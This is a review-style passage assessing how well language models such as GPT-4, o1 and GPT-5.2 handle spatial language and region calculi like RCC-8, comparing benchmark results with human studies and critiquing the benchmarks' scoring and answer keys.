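In the rating task, GPT-4 and the Zhipu model rated correct statements clearly higher than incorrect ones, while the other three models rated both about the same. GPT-4 did well on "above", "below" and "left" but worse on "right". Wu and Deng speculate that "left" is more common in text because most people are right-handed. The test used only one prompt and two pairs of objects, so it's too early to look for a cause of this difference.

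Their comparison also doesn't fully separate correct positions from incorrect ones. They divided the grid into overlapping blocks, so the left-hand block that they compared with the upper one contains nine cells that are also above the reference object. A model that understood "above" perfectly would rate those cells highly too.

People's ratings peak along the axes and decline on either side, but none of the five models' ratings showed this pattern. GPT-4 even rated "below" higher towards the bottom left than straight down. Wu and Deng conclude that models lack the human advantage along the axes, and that spatial language is therefore not equivalent to spatial representation. This is the most interesting result in the paper, but it is narrower than that conclusion suggests. The human advantage includes more accurate memory for positions on the axes, which Wu and Deng didn't test in models.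 In the naming task, Llama 3 8B did show a clear axis pattern, though fewer than a third of its answers were valid.

A more serious problem is that the people saw pictures and the models got coordinates. A model can check whether a ring at [7,5] is above a computer at [4,4] just by comparing 5 with 4. By that test, the ring is as much "above" the computer as it would be at [4,7], so equal ratings would be sensible. When Vanooteghem and Schaeken asked people to judge descriptions true or false instead of rating them, nearly everyone answered "true" almost every time. Flat ratings from a model may therefore mean that it treated "appropriate" as "true".

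Giving a model coordinates could just as easily make it seem to understand space as people do when it doesn't. Regier and Carlson's formula needs only positions and some arithmetic, so a model that worked out the angle could imitate the human template without any further sense of space. Coordinates can affect a model even when it also has a picture. *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (2026) reports that a model given both tended to extrapolate from the numbers and made errors as a result.

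### Later models

The nearest comparable test uses images. In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved one ball around another in steps of 10 degrees and recorded the probability nine models gave to "yes" when asked, for example, whether the first ball was to the left of the second. They compared the results with the curve (cos θ + 1) ÷ 2, where θ is the angle from the ideal direction. The curve falls smoothly from 1 in the ideal direction to 0 in the opposite direction.

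GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, but its probabilities changed more erratically from one step to the next than those of random answers. For "behind", its performance dropped sharply at the ideal position, where people's ratings are highest. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to competing readings of the word. However, they chose the curve they compared the model with for its geometry, and they acknowledge that the regions people accept vary with the person and the situation. Erratic probabilities are a fault by any standard, but the model's distance from that curve doesn't measure how far it is from people's judgments.

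Researchers have tested newer models on grids described in text, but they scored whether the models gave correct directions and did not collect graded ratings. In *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), some models misidentified the vertical axis, although the prompt specified it, and gave answers such as "the block is below and above me".

No one appears to have repeated the rating task on models from 2025 or 2026. Wu and Deng's findings describe older models, and we don't know whether current ones share the human templates. A repeat would be more informative if it included a third object, as Vanooteghem and Schaeken's study did. When the third object was present, their participants no longer gave a bonus to positions exactly on an axis, and they gave lower ratings to objects further away. A model that only calculated the angle between the two named objects would show neither change.

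## Can models reason about contact, overlap and containment?

People's ratings of "above" and "left" are graded, so a model can only match them more or less closely. Contact, overlap and containment allow stricter tests because many inferences from them, like the one about the ring, the box and the drawer, are either valid or invalid. Several of these tests use RCC-8, a calculus that David Randell, Zhan Cui and Anthony Cohn published in 1992. Cohn also co-authored some of the tests.

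### Eight relations between regions

RCC-8 treats everything as a region with an interior and a boundary. Its eight relations are base relations, meaning exactly one holds between any two regions.

| Relation of x to y | Short name | Meaning | Example (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | DC | they share no point, not even on their boundaries | Portugal, Italy |
| Externally connected | EC | their boundaries touch but their interiors don't overlap | Portugal, Spain |
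| Partially overlapping | PO | they share some area, and each also has area of its own | Russia, Europe |
| Tangential proper part | TPP | x is inside y and touches y's boundary | Kenya, Africa |
| Non-tangential proper part | NTPP | x is inside y, clear of y's boundary | Chad, Africa |
| Inverse of TPP | TPPi | y is inside x and touches x's boundary | Africa, Kenya |
| Inverse of NTPP | NTPPi | y is inside x, clear of x's boundary | Africa, Chad |
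| Equal | EQ | they are the same region | the city of Berlin, the state of Berlin |

All eight can be built from one idea, connection. C(x, y) means that x and y share at least one point, counting their boundaries. From this the calculus defines "part of" and "overlaps":

P(x, y) ≡ ∀z [C(z, x) → C(z, y)]

O(x, y) ≡ ∃z [P(z, x) ∧ P(z, y)]

A region x is part of y if everything connected to x is also connected to y, and two regions overlap if some region is part of both. Two regions are externally connected if they connect without overlapping. The calculus distinguishes Kenya's case from Chad's by whether some third region is externally connected to both the part and the whole. The Indian Ocean touches both Kenya and Africa from outside, but no region does so for Chad and Africa, because anything that touches Chad from outside overlaps Africa.

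RCC-8 leaves out much of what "in" and "on" convey. It does not represent support, so a cup standing on a table and a cup pushed against the table's side both count as externally connected to the table. A fish in a bowl counts as disconnected from the bowl because water separates the fish from the glass.

### Converse, composition and neighbours

Testers usually ask three kinds of question about a calculus like this. The easiest is about the converse, which is how y relates to x, given how x relates to y. For example, if x is a tangential proper part of y, then y has the inverse relation, TPPi, to x. "Disconnected", "externally connected", "partially overlapping" and "equal" are their own converses.

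Composition takes more work. Suppose a meadow touches a pond from outside, and the pond lies strictly inside a park. The possible relations between the meadow and the park follow in three steps:

1. The meadow and the pond share a point on their boundaries. Since the pond is clear of the park's edge, that point is in the park's interior, so some of the meadow is in the park too. This rules out DC and EC.
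2. If the meadow contained the whole park or coincided with it, it would also contain the pond, but it only touches the pond. This rules out TPPi, NTPPi and EQ.
3. The other three are all possible. The meadow may extend beyond the park's fence (PO), stop at the fence (TPP) or lie clear of it (NTPP).

In symbols, EC ∘ NTPP = {PO, TPP, NTPP}. A composition table lists the possible results for each of the 64 pairs of relations. Some pairs rule out nothing. For example, if a spoon is apart from a cup and the cup is apart from a plate, any of the eight relations could hold between the spoon and the plate.

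Two relations are conceptual neighbours if one can turn directly into the other as the regions move or change shape. A small disc sliding into a large one passes through DC, EC, PO, TPP and NTPP in that order, and it can't skip a stage. "Equal" has five neighbours. For example, if two identical discs coincide and one slides sideways, they immediately overlap in part, but if one shrinks towards its centre, it is immediately inside the other and clear of its boundary.

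Many answers are lists, so testers need a way to score a list that is partly wrong. The Jaccard index is the number of relations that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If a model answers the meadow question with PO, TPP and EC, the lists share two relations out of four, so it scores 0.5. A model that lists all eight relations scores 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375, even though it has ruled none out. Under strict scoring, both answers get zero.

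### From 0.69 to over 99%

In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell asked six models for 49 compositions, leaving out those that involve "equal", and repeated each question 30 times. The best model had a mean Jaccard index of 0.69, compared with 0.31 for guessing. When made-up names replaced the usual names of the relations, the best score fell to 0.58. If guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, that is a drop from 55% to 39%, so the models seemed to depend a good deal on names familiar from their training data. They were also biased against the converse relations, in which x contains y.

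Reasoning models did far better. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?*, Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2025) gave seven of them the definitions and asked for the composition table one cell at a time. OpenAI's o3 reached a mean Jaccard index of over 99%. The models still did worse when the prompt hid the usual names. Gardelakos and colleagues found no bias for or against any particular relation, although Cohn and Blackwell later cited their paper as evidence of such a bias.

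### QSTRBench

In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) extended their test to 1,806 questions about nine calculi and gave them to 32 models. Of these questions, 102 are about converses, 102 about neighbours and 1,602 about compositions. They put each question in a separate chat, with a plain English definition of every relation in the calculus.

They also replaced the Jaccard index with strict scoring, which counts a list as wrong if it has even one relation too many or too few. They did this because they think a language model should meet the same standard as existing logic programs, which would get every question right if someone translated the questions for them. Strict scoring also makes lucky guesses very rare. Eight relations allow 255 possible lists, so a random one is right about 0.4% of the time.

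Among OpenAI's models, accuracy rose from 0.06 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in January 2024, to 0.92 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 and set to high reasoning effort. In between, GPT-5 scored 0.90, but its successor, GPT-5.1, scored only 0.22. GPT-5.1 automatically adjusts how much it reasons, and on these questions it wrote an average of 24 tokens, or pieces of words, while GPT-5 wrote 4,149. This is good evidence that writing out steps matters here, since a large drop in spatial knowledge between the two models is unlikely.

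The overall score says less about space than it seems to. Three of the nine calculi concern time and supply 49% of the questions. RCC-8 supplies only 80 questions, or 4%. The scores on the four topological calculi are more useful:

| Calculus | Base relations | Questions | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC-5 (ignores whether boundaries touch) | 5 | 35 | 95% | 100% (o3) |
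| RCC-8 | 8 | 80 | 95% | 94% (GPT-5) |
| Nine-intersection model | 8 | 80 | 95% | lower |
| RCC-22 (adds hollows and gaps) | 22 | 528 | 78% | 79% (Grok 4) |

The paper names GPT-5 as the best model on RCC-8, with 14 errors in three runs of the 80 questions, but its breakdown for GPT-5.2 shows 12 errors, so the two performed about equally well.

Most models do best on converses, then compositions, then neighbours. On RCC-8, GPT-5.2 got 11 of 24 neighbour answers wrong, but only 1 of 192 composition answers. The 2024 task of filling in the composition table is therefore close to solved, even under the harsher scoring.

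Weaker models still fail on inferences that seem trivial. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, got the abstract form of the ring, box and drawer question wrong. If x is a proper part of y, and y is a proper part of z, then x must be a proper part of z. GPT-4o answered that x and z could also be equal. Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered that they could overlap partly or not at all.

A slight difficulty with converses may remain. GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 1,267 reasoning tokens on RCC-8 questions involving TPPi, the converse of TPP, and 1,053 on those involving TPP. This difference may mean little because the counts varied so much from question to question, although RCC-5 showed the same pattern.

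GPT-5.2 is a year old, and newer models may do better. In *RCC-8 as a Benchmark for Diagrammatic Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Blackwell and Cohn (2026) report that state-of-the-art models answer composition questions "remarkably well", but that no model was fully reliable across their tests, which included recognising and drawing diagrams.

### Hollows and gaps

RCC-22 comes closer than RCC-8 to the everyday meaning of "in" because it uses a region's convex hull. On a flat surface, this is the shape that a rubber band stretched around the region would enclose. The hull of a bowl includes the space where the fish swims. When two regions don't overlap, RCC-22 records whether each lies outside, partly inside or inside the other's hull, which gives nine combinations. It excludes the one in which each is inside the other's hull, and splits the remaining eight according to whether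 the regions touch. These 16 relations, plus six kept from RCC-8, make 22. The fish is inside the bowl's hull, the bowl is outside the fish's hull, and they don't touch.

RCC-22 was the hardest calculus in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 averaged 78% on it, but answered only 67% of the questions correctly on all three runs. The number of relations can't be the whole explanation, because one of the time calculi has 25 and GPT-5.2 got 98% of those questions right. Cohn and Blackwell note that few papers discuss RCC-22 and that nobody had published its neighbours before. Hulls are also harder to picture than time intervals, and the relations have unwieldy names, one of which takes nine tokens to write. OpenAI's o1 did best on RCC-22 when short made-up names replaced the originals. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that this may have forced it to reason instead of relying on memory, though simpler spelling could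 have had the same effect.

Some of the errors are too regular to look like guessing. GPT-5.2 got whole blocks of questions wrong on every run when one statement placed two regions wholly outside each other's hulls and the other placed one region partly or wholly inside another's hull. The model may consistently misapply "outside", or its answers may depend on an assumption that isn't in the answer key, such as that each region is a single piece.

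### Memory or reasoning?

Thousands of papers cite RCC-8, so a model could do well from memory. Cohn and Blackwell examined this by varying the prompt for o1, a reasoning model from December 2024. Most changes made little difference to its accuracy on the 80 RCC-8 questions. These are the results they report for the most informative prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual short names, no definitions | 0.81 |
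| Definitions attached to the wrong names | 0.80 |
| Full names written between x and y | 0.71 |
| Definitions as formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code | 0.65 |
| Text diagrams with nonce names | 0.53 |

The first result shows that o1 could answer most of the questions from what it had learned in training. In the second test, the prompt defined "PO" as disconnected, "EC" as equal, and so on for all eight relation names. o1 would have failed if it had relied on the names' usual meanings, so it must have used the definitions. But the definitions were in familiar wording, so, as Cohn and Blackwell point out, o1 may have recognised the relations from their descriptions and then drawn on what it remembered about them.

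Made-up names alone also had little effect on o1's performance, whereas in 2024 they removed a good part of the best model's lead over guessing.

The text diagrams show each relation as a strip of letters, with X for space that only x occupies, Y for space that only y occupies and B for space they share. "Partially overlapping" is XXBBYY and "externally connected" is XXXXYYYY. When the prompt also gave the usual RCC-8 names, o1 did about as well as with ordinary definitions. With made-up names, which gave o1 little to draw on from memory, its score fell to 0.53. Cohn and Blackwell take this as a sign that o1 is less able to reason with diagrams, which they describe as easy for people to understand.

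A strip has only one dimension, but the answer key is for regions in general. Suppose x touches y and y touches z. On a map, x and z can touch as well, as France and Germany do when y is Belgium. On a strip, an unbroken region y has only two ends. If x and z are at opposite ends, they are disconnected. If they are at the same end, they start from the same point, so one contains the other or they are equal. So x and z can't touch from outside or partly overlap, yet the key lists both as possible. A model that reasoned faithfully from the drawings would get this question wrong. The prompt does mention that the drawings are one-dimensional illustrations, and it's unclear how much of the drop this problem explains. Cohn and Blackwell also didn't test whether people given the same strips would produce the answers in the key.

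Blackwell and Cohn found little evidence that asking models to reason with diagrams improved their answers. The best vision models had trouble with pictures in which two shapes touch at exactly one point, much as older models had trouble placing one cube exactly on top of another. *MindTopo* (2026), which tests topology in images and goes beyond RCC-8 to include order and knots, reports that all 13 models it tested were better at identifying relations than at planning with them.

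### Can "overlapping" turn directly into "equal"?

GPT-5.2 made one RCC-8 error, which appeared in all three runs. When asked for the neighbours of "partially overlapping", it correctly named EC, TPP and TPPi but left out "equal". It also left out "equal" in RCC-5.

One possible excuse is that a rival formalism has no such link. The nine-intersection model, developed by Max Egenhofer and colleagues, divides the plane into the interior, boundary and exterior of each region. It then records in a table of nine yes-or-no cells whether each part of region x, such as its interior, shares any points with each part of region y, such as its boundary. For one-piece regions, the model gives eight relations that match those of RCC-8, with the same converses and compositions.

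It replaces neighbours with "closest" relations, which it finds by counting the cells that differ. If two regions partly overlap, all nine cells are "yes". If they are equal, only the interior–interior, boundary–boundary and exterior–exterior cells are "yes". "Overlap" therefore differs from "equal" in six cells, but from each of "meet" (the counterpart of EC), "covers" and "covered by" in only three. By this measure, GPT-5.2's list for "partially overlapping" would be right.

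But a difference in convention probably doesn't explain the error. The RCC-8 prompt defined a neighbour as a relation that could come next during continuous movement or deformation, with no other relation needing to hold in between. "Equal" meets that definition, because two identical discs that partly overlap can slide together until they coincide. On one of its three runs, GPT-5.2 answered the question about "equal" correctly, so it must have included "partially overlapping" in that list. Links in the RCC-8 diagram have no direction, so if it had been following the nine-intersection convention, it would have left the link out of both answers. It may have missed the case because two overlapping shapes can coincide exactly only if they have the same size and shape at that moment, which is easy to overlook when picturing two shapes in motion.

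GPT-5 made similar mistakes. Nine of its 13 wrong neighbour answers on RCC-8 mistakenly included or omitted "equal". But GPT-5.2 got every composition involving an identity relation right in all nine calculi, so Cohn and Blackwell's conclusion that models seem to misunderstand identity fundamentally goes too far for the best models.

Convention matters more in the nine-intersection questions, where some of the GPT-5.2 answers counted as errors appear to be correct. The prompt defined the closest relations as those with the smallest non-zero distance. "Meet" differs from "disjoint" in one cell, because the boundaries touch only in "meet", and from "overlap" in three.

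| Relation | Smallest distance | Next smallest | Answer key | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet | disjoint (1 cell) | overlap (3) | disjoint, overlap | disjoint |
| Covered by | inside (1 cell) | overlap, equal (3 each) | inside, overlap, equal | inside |

In both cases GPT-5.2 gave the answer that follows from the prompt, and the scoring marked it wrong on every run. The answer key seems to follow a published graph that links two relations if either is the closest to the other. "Meet" is one of the relations closest to "overlap", so the graph links them, even though "overlap" isn't the closest to "meet". The same mismatch affects "covers", the converse of "covered by", and GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on "covers" every time too. Together with the first two cases, "covers" accounts for nine of its ten errors on closest relations. If its answers for "covers" followed the same pattern,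 its accuracy on the nine-intersection model was about 99%, not 95%.

Cohn and Blackwell expected counting cells to be easier than imagining movement, so they were surprised that GPT-5.2 made about as many of these errors here as on RCC-8. Once the answer key is corrected, GPT-5.2 makes fewer errors here, but its RCC-8 errors remain. It therefore seems to be much better at applying a written rule than at working out how shapes can change.

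### States and time zones

Questions about abstract regions x and y test inference, but not whether models connect the relations with real places. *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs* (Xie, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 160 questions about US states and time zones, 20 for each RCC-8 relation. The questions use everyday words instead of the technical terms: "disjoint", "touch", "overlaps", "covered by", "within", "covers", "contains" and "equals". Eight models answered the questions without definitions, with definitions, and with definitions plus instructions to work step by step. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

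| Model | No definitions | Definitions | Definitions and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 67% | 79% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 66% | 76% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 61% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 47% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 28% | 22% | 26% |

Definitions raised the scores of the three best models by 9 to 13 percentage points but left the other models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. Without definitions, models often answered "within" when the correct answer was "covered by", and "contains" when it was "covers". Xie and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding of these terms isn't grounded in space.

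Another explanation is that the models were using ordinary English. In the answer key, "covered by" means that the inner region touches the outer one's boundary, and "within" means that it doesn't. English speakers don't make this distinction. If a map shows California and the Pacific time zone both ending at the coast, the key's answer is "covered by", but most people would surely say that California is within the zone. Xie and colleagues assume that people could easily answer the questions if they knew how the boundaries met, but they didn't test this with any people.

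The results with definitions are better evidence of real errors. Some models wrote that a state's boundary touched the time zone's boundary but still chose "within". On "covers", o3-mini's score fell from 75% to 35% after it received the definitions. The models also had trouble treating two time zones as one region. Some questions would confuse people too. One is how Missouri relates to the part of Missouri that lies in the combined Mountain and Central time zones. The answer is "equals", since all of Missouri is on Central time.

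Xie and colleagues used conceptual neighbours to measure the severity of errors, counting the steps between the model's answer and the right one. When models got "disjoint" wrong, they usually chose "overlaps", which is two steps away, instead of "touch", which is one. A model that had the relations roughly right and erred only at the boundaries between them would be more likely to miss by one step.

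### Street maps and enclaves

In *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning*, Ji, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models the coordinates of real streets, land parcels and points of interest in Madison, Wisconsin. The models had to choose among seven relations, including "crosses", which applies to lines. GPT-4 did best, with 67% correct after seeing a few worked examples. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help, because an early mistake about whether two interiors intersected led to errors in the later steps. To make the test hard, the researchers chose "disjoint" pairs that were always close together and added extra points to the outlines of "equal" pairs so that the coordinates wouldn't match. These are old models, and the task is mostly geometry, which ordinary mapping software does perfectly.

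Ji and colleagues also reversed the task, giving GPT-4 one shape and asking it to produce another in a specified relation to the first. It succeeded about three-quarters of the time. It was better at drawing a polygon that contained a given shape than at drawing a shape within a given polygon, although the two relations are converses. Ji and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4's tendency to reuse the given coordinates in the new shape.

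Their third test is closer to everyday language. They collected descriptions of places in Wisconsin, Texas and California from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and compared each phrase with the relation between the two places on the official map. They then gave GPT-4 the phrases, with letters in place of the names, and asked it ten times for the formal relation. It could give more than one relation.

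| Phrase | Relation on the map | Times GPT-4 included it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "share border with" | touches | 10 |
| "is the location of" | contains | 9 |
| "is midway between" | disjoint | 6 |
| "is an enclave of" | touches | 1 |
| "is within" (a city and a municipality) | touches | 0 |

The apparent failures in the last two rows are mostly due to how officials draw maps. In Wisconsin, the Town of Shullsburg surrounds the City of Shullsburg, but the two are legally separate. The town's area has a hole where the city is, so on the map they only touch. GPT-4 answered "within", as most people probably would if they read that one place was within another and had no map. Ji and colleagues also attribute part of the mismatch to the difference between exact boundaries and people's vague sense of where places begin and end. Adding the types or names of the places to the prompt improved results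 for some phrases and worsened them for others.

An enclave is inside the land around it without being part of it, much as a fish is inside its bowl. RCC-22 can distinguish being inside something from being part of it, but RCC-8 can't. English speakers use "in" and "within" for both relations, so a tester who translates these words into "part of" will sometimes penalise a model for understanding them as people do.

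## When several arrangements are possible, do models favour the one people favour?

To fill in a composition table, a model has to list every relation the premises allow. People rarely list them all. They tend to settle on one arrangement, often the same one other people choose, and answer from it.

The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's mental model theory. According to this theory, people understand a description by building an arrangement that fits it in their heads, called a mental model, and use that model to find the answer. If the description fits several arrangements, a careful reasoner has to build the others too and check that the answer still holds. That takes effort and memory, so problems with several arrangements should be harder.

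### One description, two layouts

Suppose someone describes a table like this:

- The jug is to the right of the bowl.
- The candle is to the left of the bowl.
- The spoon is in front of the candle.
- The fork is in front of the bowl.

Where is the spoon in relation to the fork? Only one layout fits, with the candle, bowl and jug in a row from left to right, so the spoon is to the left of the fork. Now change the first sentence to "The jug is to the left of the bowl". The jug and the candle are then both left of the bowl, in either order:

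| | Back row, left to right | Front row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | candle, jug, bowl | spoon, gap, fork |
| Layout 2 | jug, candle, bowl | gap, spoon, fork |

The spoon is still to the left of the fork in both layouts. The jug makes no difference to the answer, so someone who applied rules of logic to the sentences could take the same steps in both versions. Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird compared problems of this form in 1989 and found that people did better when only one layout was possible, as mental model theory predicts.

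The second description doesn't determine where the jug is relative to the candle. But someone who had built only layout 1 would say the jug is to the right.

To study which arrangement people build, Knauff, Rauh and Schlieder (1995), in *Preferred Mental Models in Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, gave people two premises and asked for a conclusion consistent with both. They used a calculus of thirteen relations between intervals, originally designed for time, to describe space. The results supported the idea that people share a preferred model. Rauh, Hagen and colleagues (2005), in *Preferred and Alternative Mental Models in Spatial Reasoning*, found that people draw conclusions more easily when they fit the preferred model than when they fit an alternative.

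Limited working memory may not be the only reason people build a single arrangement. *Schoolchildren's Spatial Reasoning* reports two experiments in which 348 children aged eight to twelve checked conclusions about the positions of pieces of clothing. Some of the children could make notes on paper, and they drew the clothes in order without being told to. The children still strongly preferred to consider a single arrangement, even when others mattered. This is relevant to language models because a model that writes out its steps has something similar to notes on paper.

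### Blue, green and red circles

Researchers have compared language models with the people tested in *Cross-Cultural Similarities in Topological Reasoning* (Ragni, Tseden and Knauff, 2007). Twenty students in Freiburg and 20 in Ulaanbaatar received the same 37 problems, translated into Mongolian for the second group. In a typical problem, the blue circle was within the green circle and the green circle overlapped the red one. The students then turned the page and wrote down how the blue circle related to the red one. They had learned the eight RCC-8 relations from pictures beforehand and could look up the wording, but they couldn't turn back or draw. Every problem allowed at least two answers.

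The strongest preference appeared when the first circle was apart from the second and the second touched the third. Five relations were possible between the first and the third, yet 35 of the 40 students answered "disconnected". Ragni and colleagues explain this by simplicity. Two separate circles make two regions to keep in mind, whereas overlapping circles also create a shared region. Two equal circles take up only one region, but a person has to remember that it has two names.

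The published percentages show that "disconnected" was the favourite, or tied for favourite, in 19 of the 23 problems where it was possible. Ragni and colleagues write that people preferred it whenever it was possible, and Cohn and Blackwell repeat this, but it is not quite true. In the other four problems, the first and third circles were both inside the second. When the first circle was well inside the second and the third touched the second's edge from within, 22 students said that the first and third overlapped and eight said that they were disconnected. A wish to avoid overlap can't explain that. Perhaps people picture each inner circle near the middle of the outer one, where the two would overlap.

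German and Mongolian students favoured the same arrangement in 28 of the 37 problems, counting one tie. When the circles could not be separate, the Mongolian students tended to choose partial overlap where the Germans put one circle well inside the other. Ragni and colleagues treat the similarities as evidence that the preferences come from basic features of human memory and reasoning, not from language or culture. Two groups of university students are weak evidence for a universal claim, but the agreement is still striking given how different the languages are.

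People also made mistakes. About 7% of the German answers and 15% of the Mongolian ones were relations that the premises ruled out. On the problem equivalent to the meadow, the pond and the park, about a quarter of the students gave an impossible answer. They also had trouble with nesting. On a version of the ring, box and drawer question in which each circle was inside the next and touched its edge, 28 of the 40 students answered correctly. Only 21 did when the problem was reversed, so that the first circle contained the second and the second contained the third. This is only one pair of problems, but models had similar difficulty with "contains", so the difficulty may not be unique to models.

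### How often does one person match the majority?

*An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (Cohn, 2023) reports the first test of a language model on these questions, conducted in a single conversation. ChatGPT-4 gave the relation people favoured on 20 of 49 questions and an impossible relation on seven. Twelve of the 49 had only one possible answer, and Ragni and colleagues had not asked people those questions.

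For the 2024 comparison, Cohn and Blackwell used the same six models and 30 repeats as in their composition test, and asked each question in a separate conversation. They defined the eight relations in the prompt and asked for the model's "single most preferred relationship" if more than one could hold. They then compared each model's most common answer with the human favourite for each of the 37 problems.

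They first corrected one of the human entries. In Ragni and colleagues' table, partial overlap was the favourite on one problem, with 45% of the answers. But the two groups' figures were 40% and 30%, which average 35%, less than the 40% for another relation. The correction looks right because each group's printed percentages add up to 100, so the mistake must be in the average.

Cohn and Blackwell compare the models with random guessing but not with people. Ragni and colleagues published the percentage of students who chose the favourite arrangement on each problem, and adding these up gives an average student's score of 20.7 out of 37. The table compares this score with those of the models and of two strategies that involve no reasoning. The scores for the student and the two strategies are calculated from the published percentages and the composition table.

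| | Matches with the human favourite, out of 37 | Impossible relations |
|---|---|---|
| Average student | 20.7 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 17 |
| Always answering "disconnected" | 19 | 14 |
| Choosing at random | 4.6 | 16 |

Claude matched the majority as often as an average student did, and GPT-4o was not far behind. With only 37 problems, the gaps between the three models are too small to mean much. (The student's figure is very slightly generous, since each student helped to form the majority.)

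This comparison favours the models, though, because a model's most common answer over 30 attempts contains fewer stray choices than one student's single attempt. It is fairer to compare that answer with the favourite of a whole group, which also contains fewer stray choices. The German group's favourites matched the Mongolian group's on 28 problems, well above Claude's 21. To compare a model with one student, it is better to use the model's average over all its attempts. That average was 56% for Claude, the same as for the students, and between 40% and 51% for the other five models. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the averages may include the twelve questions with only one possible answer.

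So Claude agreed with people about as well as one student did, but less well than one group of students agreed with another. Cohn and Blackwell conclude that their results do not show that the models' preferences align with people's. They are right, less because the scores are low than because a program that always answered "disconnected" would match people on 19 problems, as many as GPT-4o did. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results look rather like that program's. It chose impossible relations about as often as random guessing would, so its 18 matches are almost no evidence of whether it pictures arrangements as people do.

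The four problems in which two circles lie inside a third are more revealing, because people did not favour "disconnected" on them. ChatGPT-4 chose it on all four in Cohn's 2023 test. That answer is sensible for everyday objects, since two coins in a purse don't overlap. This suggests that ChatGPT-4 was following a general expectation that different things are apart, though four answers from a single conversation can't establish that. A repeat with current models should give a separate score for the 18 problems on which people did not favour "disconnected", because a model that always gave that answer would score zero on them.

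The models don't seem to have been repeating preferences described in their training data. When Cohn and Blackwell replaced the relation names with invented words, Claude's average score fell only from 0.56 to 0.54 and GPT-4o's stayed at 0.50. The same change lowered Claude's score for listing all the possible relations much more.

### Simple or safe?

Models sometimes gave reasons for their choices that don't match the explanation for people's choices. According to Ragni and colleagues, the students they tested chose the arrangement that was simplest to build. In Cohn and Blackwell's test, some of the models' answers described the chosen relation as "safest" or "cautious", and in one, Claude picked "disconnected" as the most conservative and likely assumption.

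This contrast is weaker than it looks. "Safest" appeared in 117 of 8,820 answers and "cautious" in 22, together less than 2%. Ragni and colleagues did not ask the students for reasons, so nobody knows how many would have called separation the safe choice. A model's stated reason, like a person's, may not describe how it reached its answer.

The difference in the questions may matter more. The students had to say how one circle related to another, whereas the models had to name the relation they preferred. The word "preferred" may lead a model to compare the possibilities and choose the most likely one. A student could report the one arrangement in mind without noticing others. Cohn and Blackwell describe the two settings as essentially equivalent because the students couldn't draw either, but the students had also seen pictures of the relations and reasoned about coloured circles instead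 of x, y and z.

### Do models overlook the other arrangements?

A model that builds one arrangement and stops is likely to leave out some possible relations when asked to list them all. QSTRBench, Cohn and Blackwell's 2026 benchmark, gives some evidence on this. Across the composition questions for all nine calculi, the model left out more correct relations than it added incorrect ones in 28 of 33 sets of results. GPT-4o missed 6,111 of the 7,844 correct relations.

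That resembles people's neglect of alternatives, but GPT-4o may just have given short answers to hard questions. By contrast, all but one of the six best sets of results, Grok 4's, had more wrong additions than omissions. GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, missed only 138 of the 7,844 and wrongly added 245. Its composition answers on RCC-8 were nearly all correct, so having several arrangements to consider can hardly have hurt its accuracy there. People could not match that without paper. But listing every possibility is a different task from choosing one, and Cohn and Blackwell did not ask the newer models which relation they preferred.

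Cohn and Blackwell draw one comparison with human preferences, based on the number of reasoning tokens that GPT-5.2 wrote. The model averaged 686 tokens on RCC-8 questions involving "disconnected", but over 1,000 on those involving a part that touches the edge of the whole, and on those involving the converse relation. They say the lower figure fits people's preference for "disconnected".

The students' preference fits GPT-5.2's token counts only loosely, partly because the preference was for a relation in the students' conclusion, whereas the token counts are grouped by the relation in the question. GPT-5.2 also had to find every possible answer, and Ragni and colleagues did not measure how long the students took.

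"Equal" also fits the pattern poorly. It needed the fewest tokens by far, 132 on average, but only about 6% of the students' answers were "equal". Questions with "equal" in a premise are easy because the other premise already gives the answer. The simpler calculus RCC-5, which merges "disconnected" and "touching" into one relation, doesn't show the pattern either. GPT-5.2 wrote 401 tokens on average for that merged relation but only 304 for a part inside a whole.

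The number of possible arrangements also predicts the opposite of what happened. In the RCC-8 composition table, problems with "disconnected" in a premise allow 3.6 relations on average, compared with 2.9 for problems in which one region contains another and touches its edge. If GPT-5.2 found problems harder when they allowed more arrangements, as people do, the "disconnected" problems should have taken more tokens, other things being equal. The token counts also varied widely between questions, with an average of 686 and a standard deviation of 623. They are a reasonable guide to which questions led GPT-5.2 to write the most, but poor evidence that it finds the same problems difficult as people do.

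## Can models reason with compass directions, and do they share people's map errors?

Compass directions don't depend on the observer, so a question about them usually has one right answer. If someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, the lake is to their west. If they walk the same way along the east shore of an island, the sea is to their east. The two descriptions differ by a word or two, and the answer depends on knowing that a lake lies inside its shore and the sea lies outside an island's.

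Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, built a test from six templates of this kind.

| Scene | What the question asks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| walking south along the east shore of a lake | the lake | west |
| the same, then turning round | the lake | west |
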